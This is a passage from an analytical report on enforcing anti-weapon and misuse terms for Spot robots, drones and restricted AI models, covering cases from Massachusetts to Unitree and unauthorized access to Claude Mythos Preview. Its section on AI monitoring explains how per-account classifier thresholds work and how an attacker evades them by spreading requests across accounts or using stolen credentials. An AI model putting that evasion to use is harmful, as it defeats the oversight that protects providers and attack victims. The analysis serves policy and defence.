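The letter also makes an ambiguous exception. The companies wrote that they were not objecting to "existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. This could mean only that they did not object to tanks and missiles. It could also mean that a police force that already uses armed robots may continue to do so, perhaps with newer ones. Ventresca (2022), in *6 robot makers just promised not to weaponize their tech*, quoted the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which objected that the pledge did not rule out working with militaries. Boston Dynamics says it is committed to working with police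 and military agencies, and it lists inspecting unexploded ordnance and suspicious packages among the acceptable uses of Spot.

Ventresca noted that Ghost Robotics, which had partnered with the Department of Homeland Security to deploy robots on the US-Mexico border, did not sign. A buyer who wanted an armed robot could therefore seek one from a company other than the six that signed.

Even so, the pledge seems to have changed at least one decision. In May 2026, Semafor reported that Boston Dynamics had dropped a plan to sell Spots to a firm that equips police departments. The robots could have carried "flash-bang" grenades, which stun people with light and noise. According to a former employee, the company's ethics committee had first allowed the deal after considering how the devices might make situations safer for officers. Other employees protested, partly because the company could not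 control how the police would use the robots. Boston Dynamics then withdrew, and its spokesperson said the sale risked "undermining our anti-weaponization pledge."

The contract alone would probably not have stopped this sale. Its terms barred use in protest control, and the spokesperson said the robots would have been used only against armed or barricaded suspects or where there were hostages. She called the devices "non-lethal technology." They are designed to be non-lethal, but one former employee cited a case in which a flash-bang landed in a toddler's crib and critically injured the child. People inside the company disagreed about whether this was a weapon, although they were considering the same robot and the same policy, and a customer reading only the lease has less information than they did.

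### Drone makers' terms

DJI, the Chinese drone maker, places much of the burden of preventing military use on its dealers. In its statement on military use, DJI said that dealers agree not to sell drones to customers who "clearly plan to use them for military purposes" and not to help modify drones for such purposes. A dealer who only suspects that a customer has such a plan can still make the sale without breaking the agreement. The agreement DJI describes is with dealers, so a buyer who lies about the plan doesn't break it.

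DJI's November 2022 statement, as quoted by DroneDJ (2022), uses the word "combat", while the other statement refers to military use. An army that maps a training ground with a drone is using it for military purposes but not in combat, whereas directing artillery with the same drone is combat use even though the drone carries no weapon.

Motorola Solutions' *Drone Addendum* (2025) requires the customer to make sure that nobody modifies the drone to weaponize it. This rule is easier to check than one about purpose, because an inspector can look for a gun mount. However, it seems to allow the use of an unmodified drone to find a target for someone else's gun.

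Holybro, which makes drone parts, addresses that problem explicitly in its *Code of Conduct*. It does not sell its parts for integration into weapon systems, and it counts "systems for identifying or localizing targets" as weapon systems. Boston Dynamics could settle much of the argument over "enable" by adopting similar wording, but it might lose some police customers.

The American drone maker Skydio published a principle that it would not put weapons on its drones. Its chief executive, Adam Bry, later said that he had "gotten some things wrong." In a podcast interview quoted by EFF, he said that earlier statements had led people to believe that Skydio would stop the military from arming its drones. He now thought it "misguided" for people in a Silicon Valley office to ban uses they thought were bad. His argument has some force where an elected government already decides how its army fights,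 but it is much weaker for private buyers, who answer to no such authority. EFF took his remarks to mean that Skydio would not restrict what customers did with its drones. The episode also shows that a published principle offers little protection if the company can change its mind.

### Five hard cases

Most of these terms would forbid bolting a rifle to a robot or breaking into a stranger's network. The harder cases depend on what "weapon," "enable," "intimidate," "harm" and "authorized" mean.

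The paintball gun that MSCHF mounted on its Spot in 2021 is a borderline case of a "weapon." Perry told Digital Trends that it was "unclear" whether the project broke Boston Dynamics' terms. According to Vice's *Boston Dynamics*, the company's public statement mentioned only obeying the law and not harming or intimidating people or animals. The robot fired its paintballs in an empty gallery, where there was nobody to hurt.

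Under the 2025 wording, Boston Dynamics would not need to identify a victim, because enabling any weapon violates the terms. MSCHF could reply that a paintball gun is sports equipment that players fire at each other for fun. Boston Dynamics could answer that the gun's projectiles can injure an eye, and that a robot able to carry it could carry something worse. Boston Dynamics has the better argument about the clause's purpose, but American courts often interpret unclear wording against whoever drafted it, which would help MSCHF.

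A robot that scouts for armed officers raises the question of what "enable" means. Massachusetts police borrowed Spot in 2019 to test it in places that "may contain suspects," according to records quoted in The Nation Thailand's *Robotic dogs have been put to work*. In March 2024, after someone fired at police, they sent one into a house in Barnstable where a person had barricaded themselves. State police thanked the robot for helping avert a tragedy, according to Fortune's *Robot dog company celebrates its first shooting* (2024). Kelly described what is probably the same standoff, in which police used Spot to corner a man who had taken his mother hostage, then used tear gas.

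On a narrow reading, a robot enables a weapon only if it carries, aims or fires it. On a broad reading, it also does so by helping the people who hold the weapon, as the robot that cornered the man helped the police use their tear gas. Boston Dynamics must have the narrow reading in mind, because more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada use Spot, and the broad reading would put many of them in breach. The company's principle against "autonomous targeting systems" doesn't settle the matter, since a human operator steers Spot in such operations. The case is harder if an officer watches the robot's video and shoots through a wall at the place it shows. Holybro's wording would probably forbid that, but Boston Dynamics' might not.

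Whether the terms forbid the haunted house that Perry turned away depends on what "intimidate" means. Perry counted a jump scare as a breach, which is a fair reading if the word means to frighten someone. But it often means to frighten someone into doing something, and a visitor who has paid for a scare isn't being pressured to do anything. The contract makes no exception for people who consent.

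Perry's reading is also hard to apply evenly. John Ragosa, the trooper who operated Spot during the hostage standoff, told Kelly that "the suspect was stunned." If a harmless scare counts as intimidation, cornering a man with a robot would seem to count too. The best defense of the police use relies on the word "intentionally," because officers could say they wanted to see and contain the man and any fear was a side effect. That defense would not cover the haunted house, which was meant to frighten its customers.

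The Dallas case is easier to decide. In 2016, police there used a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives to kill a sniper who had killed five officers, as WBUR recounted. The robot was not a Spot, so Boston Dynamics' terms did not apply. A department that did the same with a leased Spot would break the ban on intentionally harming a person, regardless of what counts as a weapon. The lease has no exception for police, self-defense or emergencies. People can reasonably disagree about whether it should, because the alternative in Dallas may have been to send more officers toward the gunman.

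A harder case would be a bomb squad using Spot to place an explosive charge beside a suspicious package to destroy it. Nobody would be harmed, and the squad could argue that a charge is a tool when its target is a bomb. Someone else could argue that explosives are weapons whatever their target. Boston Dynamics' list of acceptable uses includes inspecting such packages but does not mention blowing them up.

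The last case is an authorized penetration test, in which a tester attacks a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. OpenAI allows customers to test systems they do not own only with explicit permission. It treats authorized penetration testing as an intended use of Daybreak Red, the most permissive tier. The list for Daybreak Blue does not include it, so a Blue customer with the owner's permission may still lack OpenAI's approval for the test.

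Reasonable readers can also disagree about how far the owner's permission extends. Suppose a hospital agrees to a test of its patient records system, and the tester finds a password that also opens the software supplier's servers. The hospital can't authorize access to the supplier's servers, so logging in would exceed the tester's authorization, even if only to measure the damage. The tester should stop and ask the supplier for permission.

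Security consultants also have to reconcile two of OpenAI's rules. OpenAI bars customers from extending Daybreak to their own clients, but it allows work on other people's systems with permission. Consultants can follow both rules if their own staff run the model and they give the client a report but no login. A cautious lawyer might still worry that selling the test amounts to selling the capability, and would ask OpenAI for written consent first.

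## How the terms were enforced on robots and drones

The third claim in the safety argument is that a weapon clause protects people only if the maker learns of a breach and can act on it, for example by repossessing the machine or refusing to repair it. Boston Dynamics has strong powers of this kind over a Spot that it leases and weaker ones over a Spot that it has sold. These powers had little effect on the outcome of the best-known disputes since 2019. Users or outsiders made the use public, and the only customer that gave up its robot early did so because of protests.

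### Levers under the Spot lease

Michael Perry told WBUR in 2019 that Boston Dynamics was leasing Spot partly so it could take a robot back from a customer who broke the terms. The company's December 2025 lease sets out how this works, though earlier leases may have differed.

Boston Dynamics may inspect a leased robot during the customer's business hours if it gives ten days' written notice. A customer could remove a weapon in that time, so an inspection is more likely to reveal a lost or damaged robot than an armed one. The robot may also record data about its performance and use. The lease lets Boston Dynamics use this data to answer support requests and improve its products, but does not mention using it to check whether customers follow the terms.

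A customer is in default as soon as Boston Dynamics receives "credible information" that the customer is breaking a material term or the law, or intends to, so the company doesn't have to wait for a breach. A leaked email or a boastful post online might count as credible information.

After a default, Boston Dynamics may cancel the lease, demand all the remaining rent at once and claim damages, including the robot's replacement value. It may also repossess the robot "wherever found, with or without legal process." The lease requires ten days' written notice for all of these remedies but then allows repossession without notice, so it is unclear how quickly the company can take the robot back. American law generally bars an owner who repossesses property without going to court from breaching the peace, so the company could not force its way into a locked building.

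Finally, Boston Dynamics could sue for damages. The lease normally protects both sides from claims for indirect losses, but a customer who uses Spot as a weapon or to intimidate people loses that protection. Boston Dynamics could then try to claim for losses such as orders cancelled because of publicity about the misuse, but it would have to prove them in court, long after the event.

### What remains after a sale

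A buyer owns the robot from delivery, so Boston Dynamics cannot repossess it. The sale terms also lack the lease's right of inspection. A buyer who breaks the rules still loses the protection against claims for indirect losses, and Boston Dynamics may decline to ship further orders to a buyer in default. Losing those orders could matter to a company building up a fleet, but not to someone who wants only one robot.

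Voiding the warranty is a weak penalty because the standard warranty lasts only a year, so a buyer with an older robot and no service plan has no coverage to lose. Refusing repairs is a stronger penalty because Spot is a complicated machine that sometimes falls over, but it affects the buyer only once something breaks.

The software license is the most important enforcement tool. In June 2020, Perry told the Associated Press (via NDTV) that Boston Dynamics could decline to renew a buyer's license, which would eventually deactivate the robot. The 2025 sale terms go further, because the company "may disable some or all Product functionality" as soon as a buyer uses the robot as a weapon. The lease has no such clause, presumably because the company can take back a leased robot.

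Someone who buys a used Spot from its first owner may never have agreed to the weapon clause. But the software license is not transferable, so Boston Dynamics could still argue that the new owner has no right to run the robot's software.

### Massachusetts, 2019

The Massachusetts State Police borrowed Spot for three months in 2019. The ACLU of Massachusetts noticed a police Facebook post about a robotics event on July 30, and in August it requested records of the department's dealings with four robot companies, including Boston Dynamics. It received seven documents but no written response.

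WBUR's report aired on November 25, almost three weeks after the loan ended. If the records had revealed a breach, Boston Dynamics could not have responded by ending the loan early.

No breach of the terms became known. The police said they had used Spot in two incidents and in tests, and had never armed any of their robots. But the documents gave few details of what the robot did, so the public had to rely on the police's account. Boston Dynamics knew who had its robot and could have asked for more details, a right that residents did not have.

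Thor Eells, who directed the National Tactical Officers Association, argued that existing law already offered protection, because police need a warrant to send a robot into a home just as they do to send an officer. His argument addresses much of the worry about searches, but not whether police may arm a robot once they are lawfully inside.

### The paintball gun in Brooklyn, 2021

Boston Dynamics learned of MSCHF's plans for its Spot from the art group itself, which told the company after the robot had arrived, according to the Daily Dot. MSCHF said that Boston Dynamics then offered it two more Spots for free if it took the gun off the robot. A company representative confirmed only that the company had suggested alternatives.

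Five days before the event, the company publicly condemned the plan. It warned that buyers who broke the terms would void their warranty, Vice reported. Perry told Digital Trends that the company was evaluating its legal options, but he also said MSCHF would do what it wanted with the robot. The event went ahead on February 24, with a different stranger steering the robot every two minutes.

Boston Dynamics would have been in a much stronger position if MSCHF had leased its robot on the company's current terms instead of buying it. MSCHF's announcement would have counted as credible information that it intended a breach, and Boston Dynamics could have declared a default before anyone fired a shot. The company would not have needed to prove that a paintball gun is a weapon, because the lease allows only authorized and adequately trained people to operate the robot, which rules out random visitors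 to a website.

Spot's own software limited what people could do with it. When a Daily Dot reporter tried to ram the robot into a stack of boxes, its obstacle detection kept it from hitting them headfirst, but the software did not restrict the paintball gun.

### Whether Boston Dynamics can switch off a sold robot

Accounts of what happened to MSCHF's robot differ, and they bear on how much control Boston Dynamics keeps after a sale. Before the event, MSCHF's programmer Matt Rayfield said the documentation seemed to imply that Boston Dynamics could shut the robot down. MSCHF claimed on its website that every Spot had a "backdoor override."

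Perry denied that Boston Dynamics could stop a robot instantly. He said the company could revoke the license of a robot that someone was using illegally or harmfully. He said that robot could then no longer connect to the company's server for periodic updates and "won't be active anymore." Gizmodo Australia wrote after the event that the company could disable a robot remotely, but gave no source.

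MSCHF's gallery, Perrotin, states that the company did this to MSCHF's robot through "an undisclosed backdoor." The claim is undated and comes from one side of the dispute. Perrotin also says that Boston Dynamics' partnership with the New York police launched the day after the event began, but those police had already used a Spot in 2020, so the gallery's account may be inaccurate.

According to The Conversation's *Is Spot a good dog*, the event ended with the robot "failing to function correctly," but this doesn't settle the question either. The robot may simply have broken, since it had spent hours under the control of strangers and had already fallen over twice while the Daily Dot was testing it.

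Perry's account is the most credible, because he described the mechanism in some detail and his description matches what he had told the AP eight months earlier. In 2021, Boston Dynamics could probably stop a robot it had sold, but only after a delay. The "backdoor" may just have been the license, which Perry had openly described before the event. There is no proof that the company used it against MSCHF. The 2025 terms give Boston Dynamics a clear right to disable a robot, but they don't show that it can do so at once.

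Neither Perry nor the contract gives the length of the delay, and it is unclear whether an owner could keep a robot working for longer by never connecting it to the internet. The length matters because a few weeks might be acceptable if a landlord were using Spot to frighten tenants, but would be too long to stop someone who planned a single attack.

A shutdown would not have deterred MSCHF anyway. Rayfield said it would be great for the project because it would bring "a whole second wave of press."

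### New York, 2020 to 2023

The New York Police Department leased a Spot in 2020 and nicknamed it Digidog. Officers used it to inspect dangerous scenes before entering, which is close to what Boston Dynamics recommends. The University of Michigan (2024) describes one such use at an apparent hostage situation in the Bronx.

The New York Police Department ended its contract for the robot dog Digidog, worth about $94,000, on April 22, 2021, four months early, according to CBS New York's *NYPD Ends Contract With 'Digidog' Early After Public Backlash*. A police official blamed criticism that treated the robot as a symbol of militarized policing and of how police treat poor neighborhoods. Gizmodo's *NYPD Puts Down Its Godforesaken Robot Dog* reported that city council officials had also issued a subpoena about the contract. The police shipped the robot back after using it in the field about six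 times.

The lease terms played no visible part in this. The critics objected to the police having the robot at all, which the terms allowed. WBGO (2021) pointed out that a city council proposal to ban armed police robots would not have stopped the program either, because Boston Dynamics already forbade buyers to use Spot as a weapon.

Public protest was more effective here than any contractual measure in the other cases, but its effect lasted only until April 2023, when the police revived the program. Protest also depends on people seeing the robot, and they are much more likely to notice one on a street in the Bronx than inside a warehouse or on a military base.

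### The French army exercise, 2021

In spring 2021, officer cadets at Saint-Cyr, a French military school, tried out several robots in two days of mock combat. They used Spot mainly for reconnaissance, according to Engadget's *Boston Dynamics' Spot robot tested in combat training with the French army* (2021). Another robot was a remote-controlled vehicle armed with a cannon. One soldier said he had died in the first run of an exercise and survived the second, when Spot scouted ahead.

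Boston Dynamics knew the French military had its robots but did not know about the exercise. "We're learning about it as you are," Perry told The Verge, as quoted in Freethink's *Robot dog helps military students “survive” combat training*. The school had publicized the exercise on Twitter.

The robot had reached the school through Shark Robotics, a European distributor. The school said that Shark Robotics and the arms maker Nexter had lent it the robots, while Perry said that the distributor had sold the school a Spot. If the robot was on loan, Boston Dynamics could have pressed the distributor to ask for it back. After a sale, the company would have had only the software license, the warranty and the threat of ending its business with the distributor.

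Boston Dynamics did not announce any action, and it isn't clear that the exercise broke the terms, since scouting for armed soldiers may not count as "enabling" a weapon. Perry said the company was still deciding which military uses to permit, but he called using robots to keep soldiers out of danger "a perfectly valid use of the technology." The company therefore had little reason to intervene. Still, the case shows that a maker that sells through a distributor may not know what its robots are doing, even when it knows that the customer is a national army.

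### Unitree's robots after the 2022 pledge

The Chinese company Unitree was one of the six robot makers that pledged in October 2022 not to arm their general-purpose robots. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed Unitree's four-legged B1 robots in a joint exercise of the Chinese and Cambodian armies. The robots carried assault rifles, according to the defense website War on the Rocks. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and security risks, reported that a Chinese soldier told the broadcaster such a robot could replace people in "reconnaissance and target strikes."

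The footage shows that somebody armed Unitree's robots, but not who did it or whether Unitree helped. If the army bought ordinary robots and added the rifles itself, Unitree may have kept its promise not to arm them. But Unitree also promised not to support others who did so, and to review customers' plans when possible. In May 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a US congressional committee on China's ruling party, noted that Unitree had sold robots to two Chinese universities known for weapons research. These sales raise doubts about Unitree's reviews, though the universities could also use the robots for harmless work.

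Outsiders are unlikely to get a full answer from Unitree about how the Chinese army used its robots. Austin Wang told Kharon that new Chinese rules restrict what companies may publish about the military. Even if Unitree knew more, it could not say so without breaking the law.

Unitree's business also makes it hard to review customers. By 2023, it was selling more than 60% of four-legged robots worldwide, and it sells its consumer models on Amazon. Its Go2 robot costs $1,600, Martina reported for Reuters in August 2026. Boston Dynamics can afford to discuss a customer's plans before a $75,000 sale, but such a conversation would cost Unitree much of its profit on a Go2.

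The pledge set no penalty, so the other five companies could only criticize Unitree. The consequences came from the US government. In June 2026, the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of companies that it believes aid the Chinese military. The listing bars the Defense Department from dealing with them directly, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*. A month later, the United States banned foreign-made humanoid robots on national security grounds. China rejects the claim about military ties, Chan reported in *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*. Both measures may reduce Unitree's sales in America, but they would do little to stop the Chinese army from putting rifles on robots it already has.

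### Drones sold through dealers

Drone makers that sell through dealers face the same difficulty Boston Dynamics did in France. To enforce its dealers' promise not to sell for military use, DJI would have to learn of a sale and show that the dealer knew what the customer intended. It could then stop supplying the dealer, but the customer would still have the drone.

Police drones raise a different problem because the customer may want to arm them openly. Writing for EFF, Guariglia (2026) warned in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* that there was little regulation of such drones and "precious little time" to act. A maker that doesn't object to armed police drones has no reason to ban weapons in its contract or to enforce a ban.

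### Replacing contract terms with law

Boston Dynamics has largely agreed with Kade Crockford's objection that terms of service are "just insufficient" without a law. The company and the ACLU of Massachusetts backed a state bill against armed robots, which Boston Dynamics argued would protect the public and "bring stability to an emerging market." One of the company's lawyers testified for a later version of the bill in July 2025 (Wessling, 2025, *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots*).

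Boston Dynamics gives up little by supporting the bill, since it already forbids its customers to arm Spot. The bill would hold its competitors to the same rule and would let police keep using unarmed robots. The company's support may still be sincere, but a maker that sells armed robots would presumably see the bill differently.

The version before the Massachusetts House, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), would make it a crime to knowingly make, sell, own or operate a robot or drone with a weapon mounted on it. A first offense would carry 18 months to five years of imprisonment. The bill would also forbid using a robot to threaten a crime, criminally harass someone or physically restrain a person. Anyone harmed by a violation could sue and, if they won, recover legal fees. The Spot contracts do not give outsiders a right to sue.

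The bill also defines a weapon, which the contracts do not. A weapon is any device designed to threaten or to cause "death, incapacitation or physical injury to a person." Flash-bang grenades would probably qualify because they are meant to incapacitate. The bill would therefore have settled the question that divided Boston Dynamics' employees over the police equipment deal the company dropped in 2026. Paintball guns are a less clear case, because the definition includes "kinetic impact projectiles" but a paintball gun is designed for sport. A group like MSCHF could ask the state attorney general for an entertainment waiver, and would be wise to, because it would otherwise risk a mandatory prison term.

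Limited exemptions cover the US military, the state's National Guard and defense contractors. Police could use armed robots to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026) described the property exemption more loosely, as permission to use weaponized robots for "imminent threats," but the bill's text mentions only destroying property. Police could use a robot to blow open a door and reach a hostage, but neither exemption would let them kill a gunman with one, as Dallas police did in 2016.

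The transparency rules would apply only to robots that carry a weapon or "disrupter technology." Police would need a warrant to send such a robot onto private property whenever an officer would need one, and would have to report each use every quarter. An unarmed Spot would be exempt, so the public would not have learned of the 2019 trial in Massachusetts any sooner under these rules.

The House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 in May 2026. As of June, that bill and the Senate's own bill, *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (2025), were both with the Senate's Committee on Ways and Means, according to *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mintz. Mintz said the measure would probably have to pass by July 31, when the formal session ended.

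California's legislature unanimously approved a similar bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 because he thought it would restrict useful police work with robots too much. Debate over what such laws should contain continued at the end of November 2026, when EFF published *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026).

A law would still depend on someone noticing the armed robot, and Massachusetts could not enforce its law against the Chinese army. The main advantage of a law over a contract is that prosecutors and injured people could act even if the maker did not want to. A law would also bind second-hand owners and customers of makers that have no weapon clause. Mintz notes that people in other parts of the country are selling robots with flamethrowers and mounting machine guns on robot dogs.

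### Levers not used and levers that did not exist

The table separates means of enforcement that a maker had but did not use from those it did not have. A maker may have a good reason not to use one, such as the lack of any breach, but a maker without one can't stop a breach even if it wants to. All five cases became public because somebody publicized them or saw the robot at work, so they are weak evidence of how often customers break the terms unnoticed.

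| Case | Who made the use known | Levers not used | Levers that did not exist | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts State Police, 2019 | The ACLU, through a records request | Repossession and cancellation; no known breach | A way for residents to enforce the terms | The loan ended after three months |
| MSCHF, 2021 | MSCHF itself | License withdrawal in time for the event; later use disputed | Repossession; probably instant shutdown | The event went ahead |
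| New York police, 2021 | Police, by using the robot in public | Repossession and cancellation by the maker; no known breach | None needed | Police canceled after protests and revived the program in 2023 |
| French army, 2021 | The military school and the press | Pressure on the distributor; breach unclear | Repossession, if the distributor had sold the robot | No announced action by the maker |
| Unitree robots with rifles, 2024 | Chinese state television | Unclear, because Unitree's dealings with the army are not public | A penalty in the 2022 pledge | US restrictions on Unitree in 2026, based on security concerns |

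## How the terms were enforced on AI models, and whether access stayed with the chosen users

The third claim in the safety argument is that makers can notice and stop breaches, which should be much easier for AI developers that host their models than for robot makers. Hosting also helps with the fourth claim, that access stays with the chosen users, because a stranger who gets in still has to send every request through the provider's computers. Yet in April 2026, a small group of outsiders reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model in Project Glasswing, for about two weeks before journalists made it public.

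### From a logged request to a suspended account

Enforcement on a hosted model usually starts with logging. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain a customer's prompts, the model's responses and the results of classifiers (programs that check for signs of forbidden use). By default, it keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people.

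Monitoring is mostly automated, and people decide the cases that software can't settle. In *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older description of its methods, Anthropic said it set rules and thresholds that triggered automatic actions or reviews. Its staff then decided the borderline cases and checked whether the classifiers were working properly.

Once a provider is convinced of a breach, it can suspend the credentials that were used. In Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI approves an organization's ID, its API keys and the IDs of particular users, so it could presumably shut out one employee without cutting off the whole company. The program's addendum lets OpenAI suspend a customer without a refund whenever it thinks this necessary, "in its sole discretion." OpenAI doesn't have to prove a breach first, or give the ten days' notice that Boston Dynamics owes a leaseholder.

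Customers must also tell OpenAI immediately if they reasonably suspect that anyone, including their own staff, has misused their access. But reporting can be expensive, because most customers must reimburse OpenAI, without a cap, if their credentials are used in breach of the addendum and OpenAI has to pay an outsider who was harmed. A company that learns its own tester broke into a stranger's server may well consult lawyers before reporting it.

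### Why one request is rarely enough

A provider often can't tell from a single request whether a tester or an attacker sent it. A request for a script that checks which servers have a certain flaw is routine if the servers' owners have agreed to the test, but the text may not show whether they have.

In September 2026, Anthropic argued in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. A provider that checks each interaction separately and then deletes it would miss the pattern.

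An example with invented numbers shows how the stored data helps. Suppose a classifier flags 2% of an honest tester's requests and 10% of an attacker's. A single flag is weak evidence, because an attacker's request is only five times as likely to be flagged and honest testers far outnumber attackers. Suppose the provider also stores 100 requests from each account and investigates every account with at least seven flags. If the flags occur independently, the provider would investigate 88% of the attackers and 0.4% of the honest testers.

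An attacker can get around this by spreading the 100 requests over ten accounts. Each account would then have one flag on average, and almost certainly none would reach seven. To detect the attack, the provider would have to work out that one person was using all ten accounts. Vetting makes the attack harder because the attacker would need ten approved identities or ten stolen logins.

Anthropic said, however, that some of the attempted misuse it had recently seen involved credentials stolen from business customers. It said such thefts are hard to detect unless the provider can monitor traffic for abnormal behavior. A thief who uses a vetted customer's login also benefits from the trust that customer earned.

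### Logs that providers agreed not to keep

Banks, hospitals and law firms often have strict rules about who may store their clients' data. Many therefore want zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep prompts or responses after processing a request. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks may be visible only across several interactions, while its existing checks for these customers looked at each interaction alone.

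Anthropic's 30-day retention rule of June 2026 addressed this blind spot, but many regulated companies found it hard to use models under that rule. In August, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. It looks for misuse across related interactions and sends the company only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI planned to start introducing it in September.

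Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. Customers can keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's automated systems search recent traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the system entered public beta only in late November. In the meantime, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. It therefore accepted, for almost three months, the blind spot that the 30-day rule was meant to remove, though only for publicly available models.

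The arrangements that OpenAI and Anthropic describe differ in who holds the data and who can look into a warning:

| Arrangement | Who stores the content | Who can look into a warning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's standard logs | OpenAI, usually for up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's zero data retention | Nobody, apart from images flagged as possible child sexual abuse | Nobody can reread the text later |
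| Zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | OpenAI's automated systems, which send it a narrow signal |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI, in encrypted logs | Automated systems only, unless the law requires human review |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI, but only flagged content | OpenAI's staff |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with customer storage | The customer | The customer's staff |

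OpenAI can impose Safety Retention on a particular customer to investigate or prevent severe risks, but it must first notify the customer in writing, which would warn a dishonest customer. This warning matters less if someone has stolen an honest customer's login, because the notice goes to the victim.

Anthropic's system has a similar weakness. Its alerts go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that the customer's security team now has to staff the alert queue. A large bank can probably do that well, and it knows better than Anthropic whether an employee had a good reason for an odd request. But the alerts are of little use if the customer's management approved the misuse or nobody reads them. Anthropic's announcement does not explain what Anthropic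 would do if a customer ignored an alert.

### The people behind a customer's account

A provider vets its customer, but other people may be sending the requests. Two early examples come from products that developers built on GPT-3 during its private beta. In the game AI Dungeon, the terms were broken by players, whom OpenAI had not selected. With the chatbot service Project December, the dispute was over the product itself. When a user breaks the terms, the provider can see the offending text but may not know who wrote it. It can ask the developer to deal with that person or suspend the developer's account, which cuts off every other user too.

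OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for their users' behavior. This is reasonable, since the customer knows those users and OpenAI keeps no record of what they wrote. But enforcement then depends on how well the customer monitors them.

Cloud platforms add another company between the provider and the user. Members of Trusted Access for Cyber can use OpenAI's models through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models from several developers. The addendum still applies there, alongside a separate services agreement for Bedrock. If a login is stolen, OpenAI and Amazon may each hold only part of the information needed to detect the theft.

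Some resellers operate without the provider's approval. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but *Claude non è in vendita in Cina?* (Dini, 2026) describes an enormous grey market that gives thousands of Chinese developers access to it. Such resale can let many unknown people use a model through accounts that look ordinary. Reselling a restricted model would be harder, because the reseller would first need an approved account. But buyers would probably pay more for a model they couldn't get elsewhere, so an approved user would have more to gain by selling access.

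Chosen users can share their access for reasons other than money. In 2024, artists whom OpenAI had invited to try its video model Sora gave the public access to it. Vetting for criminal intent would not have identified them. OpenAI hosted the model, so it could at least switch off their access.

When a developer hands over a model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, recipients can run copies on their own computers. The developer can then no longer check usage logs or suspend accounts. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and copies were publicly available within days. A program that distributes weights therefore depends almost entirely on every recipient keeping them private, because a single leak permanently ends the restriction.

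### Unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day it was announced. They reached it through a contractor's environment. Someone who worked for the contractor appears to have helped them, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

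The group almost certainly had access, since it showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. What it did with the model is less clear, because the published accounts rely heavily on what its members told Bloomberg. They reportedly described themselves as curious and used the model, which is known for its hacking ability, to build simple websites. Tech Brew reported that one member also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

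Anthropic said that it was investigating and had found no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the contractor's environment. This is a narrow reassurance, because someone could use the model to attack another company without affecting Anthropic's systems. To rule that out, Anthropic would have needed to examine the group's requests.

Accounts of how the access ended give little detail. On April 23, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) repeated Bloomberg's report that the group could still use the model. In June, *White House Suspected of China Link in Anthropic AI Export Restrictions* (AI Pulse, 2026), a short summary of an article in The Verge, said that the group had been cut off after two weeks. Neither gives the findings of Anthropic's investigation.

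If the two-week figure is right, the access ended around when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic also said it was investigating "a report." Both facts suggest the company learned of the intrusion from journalists rather than from its own monitoring, although it never confirmed this.

The monitoring may well have missed the group. A classifier that looks for cyberattacks is not designed to flag someone building a website, and the requests came from a place where Anthropic expected traffic. To catch this breach, Anthropic would have had to notice that the wrong people were making harmless requests, perhaps by comparing the requests with the work it had hired the contractor to do.

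David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software security company Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak "was bound to happen." He thought thousands of people at the participating companies probably had access. With that many people, even a small risk per person can make a leak likely. If 5,000 people had access and each had a 1 in 5,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. Contractors increase the number of people with access, and the developer may know less about them than about the organizations it selected.

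Lindner also concluded that if a random Discord group could get in, then "it's already been breached by China," but the leak shows only that a capable intelligence agency might have found a way in.

The US government apparently had a similar suspicion. In June, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited one unnamed person who said the government had restricted Anthropic's models partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. In its statement on the order, Anthropic discussed a different concern, a reported way around the model's safeguards, and said the government had given it only verbal evidence of this.

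FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, estimated a roughly 20% chance that a China-linked entity had obtained meaningful access. Part of the suspicion concerned SK Telecom, a South Korean company that had access as a member of Project Glasswing. FutureSearch considered it highly questionable to call the company China-linked. Even if the description were fair, SK Telecom's access would be a vetting mistake rather than a leak, because Anthropic had chosen to admit the company.

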